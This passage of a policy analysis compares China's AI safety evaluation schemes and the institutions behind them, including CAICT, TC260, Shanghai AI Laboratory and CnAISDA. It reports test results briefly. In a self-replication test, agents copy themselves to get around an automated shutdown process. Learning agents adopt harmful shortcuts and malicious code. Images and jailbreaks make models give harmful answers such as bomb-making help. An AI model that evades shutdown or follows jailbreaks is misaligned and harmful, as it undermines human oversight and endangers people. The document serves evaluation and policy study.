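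The laboratory also tested agents that learn from experience. Some picked up harmful shortcuts from their stored memories, and many used malicious code from public repositories. A simple safety reminder cut the success rate of the malicious code from 95% to 3% with Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 88% to 87% with Kimi K2. A company that relied on such a reminder would have to check that it worked with the model it used.

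The self-replication test used the 2025 models again, in a new scenario. The team told each agent to keep its service available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate deployment that the process would not affect. Fourteen of the 21 model versions never succeeded, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 70% of attempts. The test shows whether agents can copy themselves and how far they will go to complete a task. It is not evidence that they want to survive, because the instructions gave them a strong reason to copy themselves.

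Liu and colleagues judge current risks "manageable" but call for more rigorous and continuous monitoring. Their overview table omits the zone ratings included in the 2025 version, which makes it harder to see whether the newer models have crossed any yellow lines. They also did not update the biological and chemical tests, the area where the laboratory could offer the least reassurance in 2025. Their overall judgment therefore rests on little evidence about the newer models' ability to help with biological or chemical weapons.

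The laboratory and Concordia AI issued version 2.0 of their framework in July 2026, according to the references in Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

### Independence from companies and its price

The laboratory doesn't need a developer's permission to run these tests. It downloads open models, or queries open and closed models through their developers' public interfaces. A company can't keep a bad result quiet, as it can when CAICT publishes anonymous scores, and other researchers can check the published methods. This makes the laboratory's reports more useful than CAICT's to anyone who wants to know about a particular model or a severe risk.

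But the laboratory can only test models this way once they are available, so a warning may come too late to affect the release. It has nothing like CAICT's quarterly rounds, in which companies regularly take part, and it doesn't give companies certificates to show customers. A zone rating also has no legal effect, so a developer can release a yellow-zone model without adding safeguards, as long as the model meets the filing requirements.

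The government shares some of the laboratory's concerns. Preventing loss of control is one of the principles in TC260's 2026 framework, and CAC's website has carried a commentary on TC260's framework by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, according to China Daily.

Some companies have begun to work with the laboratory's partner, Concordia AI, instead. Staff at Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, wrote the 2026 framework for open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with Concordia AI. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026). Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These terms protect the findings from the developer's influence, but a developer still has to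 be willing to commission an assessment.

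## Where do the schemes overlap, and do their institutions cooperate or compete?

Only one of the four schemes can keep a product from the public. The others produce scores, certificates or warnings, which have no legal force.

| | AI Safety Benchmark | Fangsheng | Filing under TC260 standards | Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | CAICT, with AIIA | CAICT | CAC (TC260 writes the standards) | The laboratory |
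| Compulsory? | No | No | Yes, for public services that could influence opinion | No |
| Who runs the test | CAICT | CAICT | The provider, then CAC officials | The laboratory, or anyone with its software |
| What it tests | Harmful content, bias, data leaks, resistance to attacks | Mainly ability | 31 risks, refusals, training data | Ability, values, severe risks |
| What the public sees | Scores without model names | Overall trends | Names and filing numbers, no scores | Scores with model names |
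| What follows | Publicity, and certificates promised for 2026 | Publicity | Permission to launch | Nothing formal |

### Different roles, similar questions

Developers file with CAC because they must and enter CAICT's tests for commercial reasons, while Shanghai AI Laboratory doesn't need their agreement to assess their models. The government bodies also have different jobs. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's 2026 guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, describes CAC as the regulator and MIIT as "tech support". MIIT co-signs CAC's AI regulations, and technical work by CAICT and other MIIT bodies informs them.

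The schemes overlap more in subject than in role. CAICT, TC260 and the laboratory all cover harmful content, privacy and bias. The laboratory's OpenCompass platform also includes CrowS-Pairs, an outside benchmark for bias involving characteristics such as race and age.

CAICT and the laboratory also both use jailbreaks. The laboratory's MM-SafetyBench tests whether pictures make a model easier to jailbreak. It found that a model is more likely to explain how to make a bomb if the question comes with a picture of one.

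Schemes that cover the same subject can apply different standards. A refusal that raises a model's safety score with CAICT can count against it under TC260's limits, so a company has to prepare for each scheme separately.

Repeating similar content tests leaves staff less time to study severe risks. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on conversations at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, that Chinese developers generally treated safety as a matter of compliance and already found the existing rules burdensome.

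The schemes overlap less on severe risks, because the laboratory does much of that testing, but the overlap may grow. Sheehan writes that CAC and its subordinate bodies have, over about two years, widened their attention beyond political content to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and agents. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, which he expects to become important to how the Chinese state deals with frontier risk.

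### Ties between the institutions

CAICT answers to MIIT. Shanghai AI Laboratory gets funding from the Shanghai government and works with bodies close to CAC. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the lab leads a safety evaluation group in the China Cyberspace Security Association, an industry association that CAC manages. In 2024 the group's 16 members included CNCERT, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, but not CAICT.

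The group also works on standards. According to the survey, two of the group's documents, on evaluation procedures and on personal information, may be companions to TC260's 2024 requirements. If so, the laboratory has helped shape the official assessment, even though that assessment does not use the laboratory's test results.

In July 2023, CAICT and the laboratory set up a joint centre for testing large models. The centre works on capability evaluation, standards, services for the industry, model governance, and coordination between software and hardware. The survey found that its main aim was to promote the development of large models, particularly in Shanghai, and that it paid little attention to safety. The centre is therefore weak evidence that the laboratory and CAICT, an MIIT institute, cooperate on safety tests.

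They also share partners. The Beijing Academy helped CAICT create Fangsheng and belongs to the laboratory's evaluation group. Concordia AI worked with CAICT in 2024 to collect examples of good frontier-risk management, and published a risk framework with the laboratory a year later. CAICT names OpenCompass among the open-source tools that make testing faster and broader, although it doesn't say that it uses OpenCompass for its own rounds.

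Shared staff are harder to find. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports some staff overlap between the laboratory and SenseTime, a computer vision company whose founder directed the laboratory until his death in 2023, but it doesn't report any between the laboratory and CAICT.

### CnAISDA and the safety commitments

Leaders of both institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the association's website lists Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, and Wei Kai of CAICT among its leaders.

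*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. CnAISDA doesn't test models. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English.

It took shape after a contest to become China's AI safety institute. In 2024 the United States was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, and foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Several groups then seemed to bid for the role. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Shanghai AI Laboratory announced a safety and governance laboratory with the city government that July, and *Chinese AISI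 Counterparts* speculated that this was one of the bids.

Sheehan was told that parts of the bureaucracy also competed to own CnAISDA. The government set it up as a network of existing organisations, and Singer and colleagues say this let the government avoid picking a winner. Sheehan was also told that CnAISDA comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency. If that is right, neither MIIT nor CAC won control of it.

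Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes CnAISDA as a loose network without a secretariat and offers a less flattering explanation, that this structure may simply reflect a lack of unified leadership on AI safety among Chinese research institutions. Both explanations fit the facts, since a government that has not decided who should lead also has a reason to avoid choosing.

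CnAISDA has given CAICT's work a wider platform in at least one case. In December 2024 CAICT and AIIA published voluntary safety commitments, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The text closely follows the commitments that developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul that May. In July 2025, 18 companies published examples of what they had done under six headings: risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier safety research. CAICT counted 22 signatories by January 2026.

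That same month, CAICT led the release of a revised version at the World AI Conference. AI Frontiers reports that the revision appeared under CnAISDA's name and put slightly more emphasis on frontier risk and international cooperation, but that DeepSeek was not among the second round of signatories. AI Frontiers also found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, so signing is not good evidence that a company has changed its practices.

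### Two sets of standards

TC260 writes national standards and is close to CAC. MIIT has its own AI standards committee, which works on standards for industry. Each committee has a working group on AI safety.

In July 2025, MIIT's group published a plan for a system of safety standards with seven parts: governance capability, basic safety, network security, data security, algorithm and model safety, application safety, and the use of AI for safety work. TC260's newer group is developing standards from the list of risks in the second version of its governance framework. Both groups therefore have reason to write standards on model safety.

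The MIIT committee's proposed standard on safety benchmark methods matters most to CAICT because it could make CAICT's own benchmark an official model for others. The standard was still at an early stage in January 2026. In a list of 20 priority standards, CAICT marked it as planned for approval as a project (拟立项), and it was the only one without a project number. A standard for benchmarks of general ability already had a number.

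If MIIT approves the standard, it will set out how testers should run a safety benchmark, but it won't change what a provider has to show CAC, because the filing procedure relies on TC260's standard.

CAICT calls China's standards bodies "cooperative and complementary" (协同互补). The passage names two national committees and MIIT's own committee, but not TC260. The omission may mean little, since the list is open-ended and CAICT mentions TC260's standard elsewhere in the report as guidance for companies.

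### New benchmarks

The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre is the other MIIT institute that began work on a safety benchmark in 2026. It did so because it found existing frameworks inadequate. It plans to test content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The method combines automated stress tests with human supervision. According to the South China Morning Post, the centre wants a standard testing platform to help companies comply with the rules.

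The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's standard. The matching numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence, given the centre's interest in compliance, but the newspaper doesn't say whether the risks themselves are the same. If they are, companies could use the benchmark to prepare for filing, a purpose CAICT's benchmark isn't designed for. The centre would then be competing with CAICT, another MIIT institute, by helping companies satisfy CAC.

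The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, has entered the field with a focus on frontier risk. Its director, Zeng Yi, is a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one of CnAISDA's leaders. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 94 kinds of risk in three tiers. The first tier covers basic safety, such as privacy, hate and illegal use. The second covers robots, scientific research, social manipulation, the environment and catastrophic risks. The third covers eight areas of use, including healthcare, finance and education.

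The team tested 22 models, with and without five kinds of jailbreak, and ranked 18 of them. Anthropic's Claude models were the safest overall, with the DeepSeek and GPT models level or close behind. Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models were less consistent under attack. Llama models looked safe when asked directly, but jailbreaks raised their rate of harmful answers several times over, and in some cases far more, while lowering the rate for some Claude models.

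Nearly all the models did well on basic safety and in the eight areas of use. They did worse on autonomous agents, scientific research, robot control, social manipulation and catastrophic risks. Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have trained their models on the older, better-known risks. This is plausible, and it implies that the filing tests, which concentrate on those older risks, may miss these weaknesses.

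Similarly, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long chains of reasoning, was less safe on several measures than the ordinary V3.2. Tong and colleagues take this as support for a trade-off between performance and safety. One pair of models can't establish that trade-off in general, but it shows that a safety result for one version may not hold for another.

The benchmark overlaps with Shanghai AI Laboratory's work on biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. Tong and colleagues call existing evaluations valuable, including the laboratory's 2025 report, but criticise the field for concentrating on known hazards, lacking fine detail and reusing old test data. The criticism about known hazards is hard to apply to the laboratory, which had already tested for self-replication and for agents that secretly pursue other goals.

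SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that ranks models, launched a safety benchmark before any of these, in September 2023, seven months ahead of CAICT. When ChinAI checked in mid-2025, the group had not updated its code page since January 2024. In December 2024, SuperCLUE published a separate security benchmark, DSPSafeBench, which includes jailbreak prompts, with the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. The institute also helped Shanghai AI Laboratory draft a guide that CAC's Shanghai branch had proposed for testing multimodal models.

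### How strong is the evidence of rivalry?

The duplication is well documented. At least five institutions have built or begun safety benchmarks, two standards committees have working groups on AI safety, and the newest entrants have publicly criticised existing tests. This criticism doesn't necessarily show that the institutions are competing, because anyone who launches a benchmark has to explain why another is needed, and researchers routinely list the faults of earlier work. The MIIT centre's criticism, as the South China Morning Post reports it, doesn't name CAICT.

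Claims that the institutions compete for influence rest mostly on inference. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* calls the Chinese system "fragmented by design", with agencies that pursue overlapping agendas and check one another's authority. Singer, Elmgren and Guest also wrote the AI Frontiers essay, and Elmgren and Guest wrote *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, so agreement among these three works is not independent confirmation. Sheehan's account of the struggle over CnAISDA relies on what people told him, and he warns that outsiders' views of turf wars are partly speculation. None of these analysts describes a case in which one institution blocked another's tests or refused to share data.

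Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who wrote part of the report on the 2026 conference, takes the opposite view. He saw CAICT, TC260, the laboratory and Beijing-AISI taking part in the same workshops and policy discussions, and concluded that each has a specialised role in one system. In his account, institutions in Shanghai build the technical means to test frontier models, while those in Beijing decide which risks matter and develop international standards.

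The shared partners and drafting work support Triolo's view, but his division between the cities is too simple. Beijing-AISI has built a large benchmark and tested models with it, and the laboratory has written its own framework of red and yellow lines. Institutions are also likely to present themselves as cooperative at a conference.

Graylin and colleagues include Triolo's observation that there is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. Asia Society likewise finds that China has no evaluator of frontier risk with clear authority. The institutions can therefore divide the technical work sensibly, but it remains unclear who has the authority to act on it.

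The institutions share partners, committees and documents, but so far a company that has passed one test is not exempt from the next. Cooperation would be easier to demonstrate if one institution accepted another's results. For example, CAC could let providers submit CAICT results for the risks that both schemes cover, or require the laboratory's frontier tests for the most capable models, but the filing rules provide for neither.

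Asia Society's analysts suggest that a dialogue with the United States on AI safety may push China to concentrate frontier testing in a few of CnAISDA's members and give them more power. The analysts would welcome this, but the government would have to choose among the members, which it avoided doing in 2025.
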